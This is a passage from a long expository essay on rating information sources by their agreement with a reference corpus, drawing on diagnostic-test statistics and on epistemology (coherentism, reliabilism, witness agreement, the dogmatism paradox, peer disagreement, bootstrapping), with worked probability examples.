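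Another approach corrects the figures with algebra, much like the inverted formula for s. Sherwin (2022), in *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications*, derived formulas that use the comparison test's sensitivity and specificity. In one of his examples, the comparison test has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.85, and the correction raises the new test's sensitivity from 0.76 to 0.91 and its specificity from 0.80 to 0.86. The formulas assume that the two tests misclassify people independently, which Sherwin considers reasonable if the tests work by different mechanisms.

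That assumption is false in the FDA's example. If the two tests missed sick people independently, they would both miss only one or two of the 51, but they both miss six. From these numbers, Sherwin's formulas give a sensitivity of 100.4% and a specificity of 103.7%. These impossible figures show that an assumption has failed, as with the website that copied everything. A smaller overlap in errors could produce a figure that is wrong but believable, such as the 0.856 for the website that copied half its claims.

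Impossible results can therefore help check the assumptions behind a correction. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan* evaluates software that looks for strokes on head scans, using radiologists' readings as the standard. To allow for the radiologists' mistakes, the researchers repeated the correction 50,000 times with different plausible values for the readings' sensitivity and specificity. They discarded every run that produced a negative number of patients and reported the share they kept as a sign of how well their assumptions fitted the data.

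Overlapping errors also matter when the aim is only to rank tests. *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* simulated comparisons of two new tests against the same imperfect standard. The estimated differences in sensitivity and specificity were badly biased only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the standard's and the other's were not. An agreement score is biased in the same way when it compares a website that copies the reference with one that does its own research.

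Even a low score is ambiguous, because the new test could be either better or worse than the comparison test. FDA writes that "there is no statistical solution to determining which scenario is the true situation". More information can resolve the ambiguity, and some methods estimate accuracy without a gold standard by modelling the results of several tests. FDA advises applying the best available method to at least some of the people on whom the tests agree, as well as those on whom they disagree.

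Following the same advice would expose the website that copied half its claims. It matches the reference on 772 of 1,000 claims, and 52 of those matches are wrong, so checking 100 matches would find about seven errors. An independent source with the same score would have about 1.4 wrong matches in 1,000 claims, so the same check would probably find none.

### Claims the reference does not cover

An agreement score covers only claims that can be checked against the reference. A source is most useful for claims outside it, because readers can't look those up in the reference. To rate it on those claims, a system has to assume that the source's accuracy on the checked claims carries over.

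Without that assumption, we may learn little from the score about the source as a whole. Suppose we can check a fifth of a website's claims against the reference, and about 95% of those are correct. If we know nothing about the rest, the site's overall accuracy could be anywhere from 19% to 99%.

Copying makes it less reliable to extend an accuracy estimate to topics the reference doesn't cover, because a source can copy only where the reference has an answer. The website that copied half its claims was right 75% of the time on topics the reference covers. On other topics it has to rely on its own work, which is right only 60% of the time. The inverted formula's estimate of 0.856 is therefore too high by 0.11 on covered topics and by 0.26 on the rest.

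Even for an honest, independent source, accuracy can differ between claims that can be checked and those that can't, because the mix of topics may differ. For example, a website might be right about 95% of capital cities and 60% of drug doses. If 90% of its checkable claims concern capitals, the inverted formula correctly gives an accuracy of 0.915 for those claims. If 90% of its other claims concern doses, its accuracy on them is only 0.635.

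Dong and colleagues encountered a version of this problem, for example with a website that lists businesses in South America. The triples extracted from it concern the continent's cities and countries, so a score built on them would not show whether the business listings are right. Dong and colleagues proposed filtering out irrelevant triples but left this to future work.

If a medical study includes only very healthy and severely ill people, a diagnostic test will look better than it will in ordinary use, because the intermediate cases are usually the hardest to diagnose. The FDA calls this *spectrum bias*. Similarly, a reference corpus can make a source look more reliable than it is if the corpus mostly covers well-known facts that are easy to get right.

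Agreement can also change with the mix of cases, even when individual cases are no harder or easier. FDA's guidance repeats its example with four times as many people without the disease and keeps the performance of both tests the same. The new test's agreement with the comparison test's positive results falls from 90.9% to 76.8%, because the comparison test produces more false positives in the larger group and the new test repeats only a quarter of those false positives.

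A rater can test whether a source's accuracy carries over to claims the reference does not cover by drawing a random sample of those claims and checking them another way. Dong and colleagues manually checked high-scoring websites without relying on Freebase's labels and failed no site for false facts, which is some evidence that accuracy carries over. But they sampled only from each site's top three predicates, so they did not check claims that Freebase's predicates cannot express.

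## Is agreement a reason for trust, or only a record of being right?

Suppose a website matches a trusted corpus on 95 of 100 claims. This could give a reader reason to believe the site in two ways. The matches may be evidence that the site's authors are usually right, or the site's claims may deserve belief because they fit with everything else the reader accepts. Philosophers have developed both ideas into theories of *justification*, or what makes a belief reasonable.

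### Coherentism and reliabilism

*Coherentism* is the view that beliefs are justified by fitting together. Laurence BonJour defended a well-known version in 1985 as an answer to an old puzzle. If Lucy believes she will pass an exam because she prepared well, we can ask why she believes she prepared well, and then ask the same about her next reason. The chain of reasons seems to go on forever or run in a circle. BonJour argued that coherence justifies the whole system of beliefs, and each belief as a part of it, so justification doesn't work like a chain.

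The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* lists BonJour's criteria for the coherence of a system of beliefs. The beliefs must not contradict one another. The system is more coherent when its beliefs support one another in more and stronger ways, and less coherent when it splits into unconnected parts or leaves anomalies unexplained. BonJour gave no rule for combining these criteria. An agreement score is much cruder, because it counts matches and ignores whether one claim explains another.

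*Reliabilism* holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) contrasts perception, memory and good reasoning with wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalization, which often lead to error. Someone who sees a mountain goat clearly from 30 yards has a better-justified belief than someone who glimpses it from far away, because close looks produce fewer mistakes. The believer doesn't need to know how reliable the process is, or even remember the original evidence.

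Coherentists and reliabilists disagree about how to judge a medical trial that contradicts the existing literature. A coherentist would count the contradiction itself against the result, although the literature might eventually have to be revised instead. A reliabilist would judge the result by the method that produced it, and would count the contradiction against it only if that suggested the method had gone wrong. A reliabilist would therefore treat an agreement score as a record of being right, and only to the extent that the reference corpus is right.

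### Why agreeing witnesses are convincing

The best-known argument for coherence comes from the American philosopher C. I. Lewis, who in 1946 described unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story. His argument has four premises:

1. The witnesses did not influence one another.
2. Each witness's report makes the story at least slightly more probable.
3. A false witness could have told any of a great many stories, so false witnesses would rarely tell the same one.
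4. The witnesses do tell the same story.

Lewis concluded that when witnesses independently tell the same story, it is probably true, even if it was improbable at first and no single witness deserves much trust. Dong and colleagues' method of scoring websites relies on similar reasoning about independent errors.

We can quantify the argument with a model from Olsson's *The Impossibility of Coherence* (2005). Suppose a robbery has 1,000 equally likely suspects. Each witness has a 10% chance of being reliable, in which case the witness names the real robber. Otherwise the witness picks one of the 1,000 suspects at random.

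Two witnesses both name John. If John is guilty, each of them names him with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.1009, so both do with probability 0.0102. If he is innocent, each names him with probability 0.9 × 0.001, or 0.0009, so both do with probability 0.00000081. Their agreement is about 12,600 times as likely if John is guilty, which outweighs the initial odds of 999 to 1 against his guilt.

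In general, let *h* be the initial probability of the claim and *w* the probability that a witness is reliable. After two independent witnesses make the same claim, its probability is:

(h + w(1 − h))² / (h + w²(1 − h))

| Reports naming John | Probability that John did it |
|---|---|
| None | 0.001 |
| One witness | 0.10 |
| Two independent witnesses | 0.93 |
| Two witnesses, one repeating the other | 0.10 |
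| Two independent witnesses with no chance of being reliable | 0.001 |

The fourth row shows why the witnesses have to be independent. If the second witness would have repeated any name the first one gave, the repetition adds nothing. Lewis pointed out that if independence weren't required, unreliable witnesses could serve the truth by getting together and agreeing on a story. Full independence isn't necessary, though. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, argues that a slight influence of one witness on another weakens the effect of their agreement without cancelling it.

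The last row shows why each witness needs some credibility. If the witnesses only guess, each names John with probability 0.001 whether he is guilty or not. Both name him with probability 0.001 × 0.001 in either case, so their agreement is no evidence about his guilt.

Unlike Lewis, BonJour thought that agreement could make a story credible even if no single report had any credibility, as long as the witnesses were independent. But Olsson proved that this is impossible under the standard definition of independence. Witnesses are independent in this sense if, once we know whether a claim is true, we can learn nothing more about what one will say from another's report. Their agreement can make a story more credible only if the individual reports already have some credibility.

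A match with a reference corpus is therefore evidence for a claim only if the source and the corpus each have some credibility and the source did not copy the corpus. Lewis's third premise may also fail on the web, because popular misconceptions make some false claims far more common than others.

### Is a more coherent story always more probable?

The witness argument shows that agreement can make a claim more probable. Coherentists want a more general rule, that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true as a whole, other things being equal. This rule requires a measure of coherence, and philosophers have proposed several.

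One measure of agreement is *relative overlap*, the probability that all the claims are true divided by the probability that at least one is. If both witnesses name John, the overlap is 1. If one says "Steve, Martin or David" and the other says "Steve, John or James", it is 1/5, because one of the five men fits both reports. Another measure, by Tomoji Shogenji, divides the probability that all the claims are true by the product of their individual probabilities. With 1,000 suspects, two reports that name only John score 1,000, while two that name "John, Paul or Mary" score 333. Relative overlap is 1 for both pairs because it measures how fully the reports agree. Shogenji's measure is higher for the first pair because agreement on one suspect is more striking than agreement on a group of three.

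A higher score on either measure does not always mean that the reports are more likely to be true. Olsson illustrates this for relative overlap with a die roll. If two people report that the die landed on one, the overlap is 1. If 99 people report a one and a hundredth reports "one or two", the overlap drops to 1/2, even though the hundred reports together are clearly better evidence that the die landed on one.

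Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann in 2003, and Olsson in 2005, published proofs that no measure of coherence can work in every case. Both proofs make assumptions that favour coherence: the witnesses are independent, each has some credibility, and we compare only sets of reports from equally reliable witnesses. They also assume that a set's coherence depends only on the probabilities of the claims in it, not on who made them.

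Olsson's proof uses two witnesses who make the same claim. Suppose we compare a claim with an initial probability of 0.1 and a claim with an initial probability of 0.01. The formula above gives these probabilities after both witnesses have reported:

| Chance that each witness is reliable | Claim that started at 0.1 | Claim that started at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| 1% | 0.12 | 0.04 |

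With fairly reliable witnesses, the claim that was less probable at first ends up more probable, because agreement on it is so unlikely to be chance. With very unreliable witnesses, the order is reversed. But a measure of coherence depends only on the claims, so it must rank the two pairs of reports the same way in both rows. Shogenji's measure gives 10 to the left pair and 100 to the right pair, which contradicts the bottom row. A measure that ranked the left pair higher would contradict the top row. Relative overlap avoids the contradiction only by giving both pairs the same score. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Olsson's theorem covers every measure that can give such pairs different scores.

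One might object that this comparison is unfair because the two claims had different initial probabilities. Bovens and Hartmann (2006), in *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, give an example with two sets of three claims, in which the probability that all three are true starts at 0.05 for both sets:

| Number of false claims | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| One | 0.30 | 0.20 |
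| Two | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Three | 0.55 | 0.05 |

Let *x* be the probability that a witness reports a claim if it is false, divided by the probability if it is true. Each false claim in a row multiplies the row's weight by *x*. If *x* is 0.1, the probability that all of set A is true becomes 0.05/(0.05 + 0.30 × 0.1 + 0.10 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.001), or 0.61, and the probability for set B is higher, at 0.65. If *x* is 0.5, the order reverses, with 0.17 for set A and 0.15 for set B. A measure that ranks either set as more coherent will therefore be wrong for one of these groups of witnesses.

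Bovens and Hartmann think the weakest assumption is that we can always say which of two sets of claims is more coherent. When claims support one another in some ways and conflict in others, there may be no answer.

### How coherentists reply

Michael Huemer published an early version of the argument against BonJour in 1997, but later decided that it does not refute coherentism. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?* (2011), he argues that the standard definition of independence is stricter than coherentists need. They need only assume that, once one witness has made a claim, the other is more likely to make the same claim if it is true than if it is false. He also changes the definition of having no credibility alone, requiring only that the claim become no more probable when one witness makes it and the other does not.

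An invented example meets both of his conditions. Take 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and ask two witnesses about each.

| Who makes the claim | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
| Both witnesses | 40 | 20 |
| Only the first | 20 | 20 |
| Only the second | 20 | 20 |
| Neither | 20 | 40 |

The first witness makes 60 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones, so that witness's report raises the probability that a claim is true from 0.5 to 0.6 before we know what the second will say. If the second makes the same claim, the probability rises to two-thirds. Agreement seems to create credibility that neither witness had because, once we know that only one of them makes a claim, it is true half the time, just like the claims overall. In every case that meets Huemer's conditions, a single report raises the probability before we hear the second witness. Coherentists can use his definitions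 consistently, but his witnesses do have some credibility in the sense that Lewis required.

In *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism* (2014), Conal Duddy shows that the result against BonJour does not apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details, such as the robber dropping a green umbrella. On the web, however, a shared incidental detail can also be a sign of copying.

Huemer objects to the proofs about measures of coherence on the grounds that coherence can depend on who is speaking. If one witness tells a story twice, the reports have the same content as if two independent witnesses each tell it once, but only the two witnesses' agreement is impressive. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that coherentists would give up one of their clearest intuitions if coherence were no longer about the content of reports.

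Shogenji suggested a fairer comparison, between sets whose individual claims are equally strong. If the individual probabilities have the same product in both sets, a higher score on his measure means, by definition, that the claims were more likely, before anyone reported them, to all be true. Olsson rejects this restriction because it also limits how coherent the sets can be. If the product is 0.9, for instance, Shogenji's measure cannot exceed 10/9. Olsson would hold fixed only factors that can vary independently of coherence, such as the witnesses' reliability.

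Huemer (2006), in *Against Coherence*, a review of Olsson's book of that name, answers that Olsson's rule gives the wrong result in simple cases. Suppose exercise improves a person's health directly and also through better sleep. More sleep is good for health, other things being equal. But exercise affects sleep, so Olsson's rule would let us compare a person who sleeps more but exercises less, and conclude from that person's poorer health that sleep does not help. (Huemer makes the point with abstract quantities.)

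Huemer would compare only sets in which each claim has the same initial probability as its counterpart, and argues that the theorem can then no longer be proved. This does rule out Bovens and Hartmann's example, where the average initial probability of a claim is 0.28 in set A and 0.42 in set B. But it does not rule out similar examples with four claims. In the following two sets, every claim can have an initial probability of 0.3625, and all four are true with probability 0.1:

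| Number of false claims | Set C | Set D |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| One | 0 | 0.075 |
| Two | 0.525 | 0 |
| Three | 0 | 0.825 |
| Four | 0.375 | 0 |

If x is 0.05, set C is more likely than set D to be entirely true, with a probability of 0.99 compared with 0.96. If x is 0.5, set D is more likely, with 0.42 compared with 0.39. So a measure that ranks either set above the other will be wrong for some witnesses, even under Huemer's stricter comparison.

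Other philosophers accept the proofs and defend a weaker link between coherence and truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports computer simulations by Staffan Angere in which, for almost all established measures of coherence, the more coherent set was usually also more probable. Coherence may therefore be a useful rule of thumb, though it sometimes fails.

Olsson and Schubert (2007), in *Reliability conducive measures of coherence*, consider whether coherent reports make it more likely that the witnesses are reliable. This question is closer to the purpose of an agreement score, which rates sources as well as their claims. They found that in a typical case, higher coherence on some measures does make reliability more likely, but Schubert later proved that no measure has this property in general.

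### Coherent systems that are false

Two older objections to coherentism need no probability theory. One is that many incompatible systems can be equally coherent. A library of medical journals and a library of homeopathy journals could each be consistent and full of articles that support one another. The same health page could score 0.9 against one and 0.2 against the other, and we could not choose between the scores by coherence alone.

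The other objection is that a coherent system may have no connection to the world. Olsson remarks that a well-composed novel is usually not true, yet may be more coherent than reality. Adding chapters can make the novel more coherent without making it any truer.

Coherentists usually answer both objections by giving a special role to beliefs that come from experience. BonJour held that a system of beliefs is justified only if it attributes high reliability to a reasonable variety of beliefs that arise spontaneously, without inference, such as the belief that there is a cup on the table. Such beliefs keep arising whether or not they fit the rest of the system, so a false system should have trouble accommodating them. If readers of the homeopathy library kept observing patients who did not recover as predicted, those observations would eventually count against the library.

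The answer works only if observations tend to be accurate. A system of beliefs can include a false belief that its observations are reliable. Olsson suspects that all the justification in BonJour's theory comes from its requirement about observations and none from coherence. If observations have some credibility of their own, the theory becomes a form of *weak foundationalism*. Foundationalism holds that some beliefs have support that does not come from other beliefs, and that the rest of our beliefs are built on them. In the weak version, that support can be slight, and coherence strengthens it. Lewis held this view, and BonJour gradually moved away from coherentism in later work.

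### Where a fixed reference fits

A system that rates websites by comparing them with a fixed corpus rewards fit, as coherentism does, but when a website contradicts the corpus, only the website's rating can change. Coherentism treats all beliefs as equal members of one system, so a conflict can lead to a change on either side.

Fit with a fixed reference does avoid the impossibility proofs. Bovens and Hartmann distinguish the coherence of a set of new claims from the fit between a single claim and what we already believe. Let *c* be the probability that our background beliefs give to a claim. After a source reports it, the probability becomes:

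c / (c + x(1 − c))

If a source has an x of 0.2, its report raises the probability of a claim to 83% when the background beliefs make the claim 50% probable, but only to 36% when they make it 10% probable. For any partly reliable source, a claim that fits the background beliefs better always ends up more probable. But this result assumes that the background beliefs are right. If a corpus wrongly makes a true claim look improbable, the formula will also give the claim too low a probability.

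Reliabilism makes a similar demand. Comparing a page with a corpus is what Goldman calls a belief-dependent process, because it starts from things the rater already accepts. Even excellent reasoning can produce false conclusions from false premises, so he requires such a process to be only *conditionally reliable*: its results must be mostly true if its inputs are true. But he also requires the inputs to be justified. A program that compares pages perfectly with a bad corpus meets only the first requirement. Goldman allows that someone who reasons well from bad beliefs has, in a sense, done as well as could be expected, but he does not think this is enough for knowledge.

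Even if a corpus is always right, that might not be enough to justify believing what it says. Goldman writes that we would not regard beliefs formed by the rule of believing whatever the Pope asserts as justified, even if the Pope were infallible. He suggests that a belief-forming process should count toward justification only if it can take in beliefs with any content, rather than only statements from one named authority. "Believe whatever this corpus says" has the same form as the rule about the Pope, so anyone who follows it needs a reason for choosing this corpus.

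Using a fixed reference is closest to foundationalism, because it judges all other claims by one special set. But foundationalists usually start from something like perception, where there seem to be no further reasons to ask for. With a medical article, we can still ask how the researchers chose their patients, whether they measured the outcome properly and whether anyone has repeated the trial. So the program's builders still have to defend their choice of corpus, even though the program takes it as given.

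### What could justify the reference

One possible defence of the corpus is that experts have reviewed it. Their approval is evidence only if they tend to accept true claims and reject false ones, so this defence depends on the review process being reliable. It must also meet Lewis's condition of independence. If the reviewers learned their subject from the articles they are reviewing, they may share the articles' mistakes, and ten approvals may be little stronger evidence than one.

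Another possible defence is a history of corrections, which shows that someone looks for mistakes and that the corpus can change. Freebase, for example, could no longer change after it stopped accepting edits in 2015. But the number of corrections is hard to interpret, because 500 corrections could mean that the editors are careful or that the authors made many mistakes. The number of remaining errors matters more, and estimating it requires checking a sample of the current claims. This defence, too, depends on how reliably the editors find mistakes.

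Predictive success is the most direct evidence of the three, because the outcome does not depend on what the corpus contains. If a collection of articles implies that a drug will lower blood pressure, and the drug does so in a later trial, the collection has passed a test it could have failed. Predictive success is also a record of reliability, though success with blood pressure drugs is little evidence that the collection's articles on nutrition are reliable.

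A coherentist could accept all three defences and say that they persuade us because they fit what we already believe about experts, editors and trials. But those beliefs are about how often people and methods get things right. Defending the corpus only by how well its articles agree with one another would be circular, and someone could defend the homeopathy library in the same way.

Some references need no evidence of reliability because their entries determine the facts they record. A company's registered name is whatever name appears in the official register, so a website that gives a different one is wrong by definition. Medical journals do need such evidence, because whether ibuprofen is harmful doesn't depend on what they publish.

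## May a source be trusted less because it disagrees?

If a stranger tells us the earth is flat, most of us keep our belief and lower our opinion of the stranger. A program does much the same when it lowers a website's agreement score for contradicting the reference corpus. This reaction is often reasonable, but it can become a way to dismiss anyone who disagrees.

### Weighing a report against experience

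The best-known argument for trusting a source less because it disagrees is in Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). Hume argues that we should believe a witness who reports a miracle only if it would be a greater miracle for the witness to be lying or mistaken.

The same rule explains the flat-earth case. If the stranger is right, satellite photographs, time zones and flights around the world all need some other explanation, whereas the stranger's claim can be explained by one person being mistaken or joking, which happens every day.

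Hume's rule concerns whether to believe that a reported event happened, but a report also affects our trust in the person who makes it. Merdes, von Sydow and Hahn (2020), in *Formal models of source reliability*, describe Anna, who believes that vaccines do not cause autism and reads an acquaintance's post saying that they do. It seems reasonable for her to trust the acquaintance less. But if she had considered the acquaintance highly reliable, she should also become less sure of her own belief. *Expectation-based updating* means revising trust in a source according to how well its report fits one's beliefs.

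Suppose a reader is 90% sure of the answer to a yes-or-no question. The reader thinks there is an 80% chance that a source is good, meaning that it is right 95% of the time, and a 20% chance that it just guesses. If the source contradicts the reader, then by the rules of probability the chance that it is good falls from 80% to 53%, and the reader's confidence in the original answer falls from 90% to 59%. If the reader had started with only a one-in-a-million doubt, the chance that the source is good would fall to 29%, and the doubt would grow to only about six in a million.

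How far trust should fall therefore depends on the strength of the earlier evidence, and even strong evidence can mislead. In *Of Miracles*, the chapter that contains his rule, Hume discusses an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, because nothing in his experience resembled freezing water. But the reports were true, so if the prince thought less of the people who brought them, he lost trust in accurate witnesses.

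### The dogmatism paradox

If strong evidence lets us discount a contrary report, knowledge might seem to let us ignore it altogether. The philosopher Borges traces an argument for this conclusion to a lecture that Saul Kripke gave in Cambridge in 1972. Gilbert Harman published a version in 1973, and it became known as the *dogmatism paradox*:

1. I know that my car is parked outside.
2. Any evidence that it isn't there is therefore evidence against a truth, so it is misleading.
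3. I can work this out, so I know that any such evidence is misleading.
4. I should disregard evidence that I know is misleading.
5. I may therefore disregard all future evidence that my car isn't there.

Each step looks plausible, but the conclusion would let us close our minds about everything we know.

Harman replied that new evidence can make a person lose knowledge. Suppose a neighbour says she saw a truck tow my car away. Even if she confused it with another car, her report gives me good reason to doubt that my car is outside. I no longer know it is there, so I can't use that knowledge to dismiss her report.

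Before I meet the neighbour, I still know where my car is, so I could decide to avoid anyone who might tell me otherwise. Kripke pointed out that Harman's reply doesn't explain what is wrong with that decision. *What do you do with misleading evidence?* (2004) rejects step 4 instead, arguing that we may not disregard evidence even when we know it is misleading.

Harman's reply works only if contrary evidence can lower confidence, so it doesn't apply to a reference that cannot change. If a corpus entry is 99% likely to be true, and independent sources are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, then one source contradicting the entry lowers its probability to 92%, a second to 55%, and a third to 12%. But if a program treats the entry as certain, its probability stays at 100% however many sources contradict it.

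Such a program goes further than the dogmatist, who only ignores contrary evidence. The program also counts that evidence against whoever provides it. The people who maintain the corpus can still change their minds and correct the entry, provided that they see the contradicting pages. If they read only pages with high agreement scores, they are in effect following Kripke's plan to avoid contrary evidence. (A later section discusses how this can shut out corrections.)

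### Judging a dissenter on separate grounds

A milder form of dogmatism is common in ordinary arguments. Someone reasons that a claim is true, that a critic who denies it must be wrong, and that the critic's opinion therefore doesn't matter. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* (2011) proposes a principle, *Independence*, to rule this out. Under this principle, I should not rely on the reasoning behind my own opinion when I judge how much weight another person's opinion deserves. Otherwise an amateur could dismiss every expert in a field simply for disagreeing.

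In Christensen's example, two friends split a restaurant bill and work out their shares in their heads. One gets $43 and the other $45. When they disagreed in the past, a calculator showed that they were right equally often. Under Independence, they can consider this record, or whether one is tired or has drunk more wine, but neither can use the disputed calculation to decide who is better at arithmetic today. Both should therefore regard the two answers as about equally likely.

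In *Reflection and Disagreement*, Elga (2006) argues that favouring one's own answer would make it absurdly easy to gain evidence of being the better judge. Suppose you and a friend watch a long series of horse races and never find out the official results. At first you think you are equally good at seeing which horse won. If you could be 70% confident of being right whenever you disagreed, after 100 disagreements you would expect your friend to have made about 70 of the mistakes and yourself about 30. You would conclude that you were the better judge without checking any of the results. Elga adds that this would be absurd even if you really were the better judge, because comparing your answers gave you no evidence of it.

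Likewise, if the builders of a corpus started with no evidence that it was more accurate than a source, finding 100 disagreements between the two does not give them any.

### When disagreement is evidence of a bad source

Independence still allows us to use the fact that someone disagrees. In Elga's example, you calculate a share of $28 for a modest dinner and your friend says $280. Even before doing the calculation, you could have expected that if your friend's answer struck you as absurd, your friend would probably be the one who was wrong.

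Repeated disagreement can also expose a bad source, as Christensen shows with almanacs. Suppose I know that my almanac comes from a good publisher and is right 98% of the time. Of other people's almanacs, 99% are just as accurate, but 1% come from a careless publisher and are right only 1% of the time. I compare mine with a stranger's and find that they disagree on every question I look up. If the questions have yes-or-no answers and the almanacs make their errors independently, the probabilities are:

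| Disagreements in a row | Chance that the stranger's almanac is a bad one | Chance that mine is right on the first question |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 98% |
| 1 | 20% | 60% |
| 2 | 86% | 93% |
| 3 | 99% | 99.7% |

After one disagreement, I should be much less sure of my almanac's answer, because the stranger's almanac is probably a good one too. But two good almanacs would almost never disagree three times in a row, so after the third disagreement I can trust my almanac's first answer again.

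This reasoning is consistent with Independence because it relies on what I know about my publisher, without assuming that my almanac's answers are true. If I had picked my almanac at random, as the stranger did, our disagreements would show that one of us probably had a bad copy, but not which one.

A website that contradicts a medical library on many separate facts is probably unreliable, if the builders have other evidence that the library is accurate. A single contradiction is much weaker evidence against the website, and it is also a reason to doubt the library's entry.

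### Does Independence throw away good evidence?

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence* (2010), objects to giving equal weight to both sides. Suppose two equally qualified people study the same evidence, which makes a claim 20% likely. One correctly concludes 20%, and the other concludes 80%. If they split the difference, they both end up at 50%. They would also have ended up there if the evidence had supported 80%, so the evidence itself no longer affects what they should believe.

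Splitting the difference could also make careless opinions look reasonable. In another of Kelly's examples, the evidence supports 30%, but two people misread it and arrive at 70% and 90%. They compromise on 80%, although neither had a good reason for such a high figure. Kelly recommends weighing the original evidence together with people's opinions about it. Sometimes the original evidence should far outweigh an opinion, for instance when a friend with an excellent record calculates a $450 share of a bill that totals less than that.

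Christensen answers that Independence only affects how we treat the other person's opinion. The evidence still gives people who misread it a reason to change their minds, so the compromise on 80% remains unreasonable.

He also argues that anyone who takes disagreement seriously as a sign of a possible mistake has to set some reasoning at least partly aside. If the friends in the restaurant agree on the total, correct arithmetic proves that each share is $43. Nothing can outweigh a proof, so if the first friend gave the arithmetic full weight, even a crowd of expert mathematicians who said $45 would not matter.

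Kelly agrees with Elga that a general policy of favouring one's own side by 70% would be absurd. But he thinks people who interpret evidence correctly are usually better justified in believing that they did so than people who misinterpret it. Over many disagreements, those who interpret the evidence correctly could therefore reasonably conclude that they are the better judges.

*Independence and New Ways to Remain Steadfast in the Face of Disagreement* (2016) gives counterexamples to Christensen's principle and proposes a revised version. Christensen (2018) acknowledges the concern about forbidding people to use evidence they plainly have.

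Both sides can keep believing that the earth is round. For Kelly, the evidence is so strong that the stranger's opinion hardly matters. The case is harder for Independence if the stranger also rejects the photographs, the scientists and everything else we might cite, because little undisputed evidence is left. Christensen imagines a man in a foil hat who says that nearly everyone is deluded. If we had to become less confident whenever someone disagreed and we couldn't show from undisputed evidence that they were less reliable, this man's disagreement could require us to doubt almost everything.

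Christensen instead suggests that we revise our beliefs only to the extent that we have good independent reasons to think the other person is equally likely to be right. We have few such reasons in this case, so we can keep our beliefs. But a lack of undisputed evidence doesn't show that the man is unreliable. If a program had no other information about such a source, it would be fairer to leave it unrated than to give it a score of zero.

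The two views differ more when the dissenting source is competent. Suppose hospital pharmacists run a website that has published 40 drug warnings, 38 of which later trials confirmed. The website now contradicts a medical library about a drug's safe dose. Under Independence, we would compare the two sources' records on similar questions, and if the records were equally good, we would treat the two doses as about equally likely to be right. Kelly would also have us read the studies behind each dose. If the library relied on a trial with 10,000 patients and the website on six case reports, we could reasonably side with the library.

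Neither view supports trusting the website less just because its answer differs. Kelly's view favours whoever interpreted the evidence correctly, but a program that only compares answers has not interpreted the studies.

### Which grounds are separate?

A program could rate a website on 99 claims and use that score to judge the hundredth. This respects Independence if the claims are unrelated, but claims are often related. Elga describes two friends, Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Ann thinks Beth is also wrong about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants, so she considers Beth less likely to be right about abortion. Elga accepts this reasoning because it sets aside Ann's views on abortion itself.

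One might object that Ann should treat all these questions as one large disagreement. Elga replies that if Ann set aside her views on all of them, she would have no definite opinion about Beth's judgment in ethics. Christensen doubts this, since Ann would still know that Beth is intelligent, honest and familiar with the arguments.

The objection matters for agreement scores. If the reference corpus were a library of homeopathy journals, a conventional medical website could score low on 99 remedies, and a reader could then use that score to dismiss the site's criticism of the hundredth. The score would exclude the disputed remedy, but the library's entries on all 100 would rest on the same mistaken theory.

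### Checking a gauge against its own readings

Builders need a reason to trust their corpus before they count disagreements with it against other sources, and some apparent reasons are circular. The philosopher William Alston described a subtle form of this problem in 1986. An argument that a source of belief is reliable is *epistemically circular* if we have to rely on that source to accept the argument's premises. For example, I might test my eyesight by looking at a cup and noting that I seemed to see a cup and that there was one. I never state as a premise that my eyesight is reliable, but I depend on my eyesight to know that the cup is there.

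Alston thought we could not avoid circularity with perception, because every test of our senses uses our senses. He allowed that a circular argument could justify trusting them if they are in fact reliable, but a fortune-teller could use the same kind of argument to defend a crystal ball.

Jonathan Vogel drew attention in 2000 to a related procedure, *bootstrapping*, using the example of a driver with a fuel gauge:

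1. The driver sees that the gauge reads "full" and concludes that the tank is full.
2. The driver compares this conclusion with the reading and notes that the gauge was right.
3. After doing this many times, the driver concludes that the gauge is reliable.

Stewart Cohen called the general difficulty the problem of *easy knowledge*. Philosophers often use it as an objection to reliabilism. If a reliable gauge gives the driver knowledge even without evidence of its reliability, then the driver seems to know at every step that the gauge was right. Yet a gauge stuck on "full" would pass the same test, so passing is no evidence that the gauge works.

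We can test a method of checking a corpus by asking whether a bad corpus would also pass. Suppose the builders of a medical library count every contradiction between the library and a website as the website's mistake, then present the total as evidence that the library is more accurate. A homeopathy library would pass this test just as easily. It would also pass if its builders selected the websites that agreed with it most and reported that these websites confirm the library.

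Bootstrapping can also be partial, as when Dong and colleagues tested their method partly on the Freebase labels that had set its starting values.

Checking a corpus against later events avoids this circularity because it provides an outside check. Merdes and colleagues call this *outcome-based* estimation and give the example of pregnancy tests, whose results we can compare with whether the person turned out to be pregnant. Expectation-based updating has no such check, and it did not solve the bootstrapping problem in their simulations, which the next section describes.

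If outside checks show that a corpus is accurate on a topic, its builders can count disagreements on that topic against a source without circular reasoning. It would be circular, though, to then cite the source's low score as further evidence that the corpus was right.

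## What happens when belief and trust are revised together?

A surprising report can change belief in the claim and trust in the source at the same time, as in the example of Anna and the post about vaccines. Philosophers and psychologists have built models that revise both after every report and used simulations to test whether this leads to accurate beliefs.

### Outcomes and expectations

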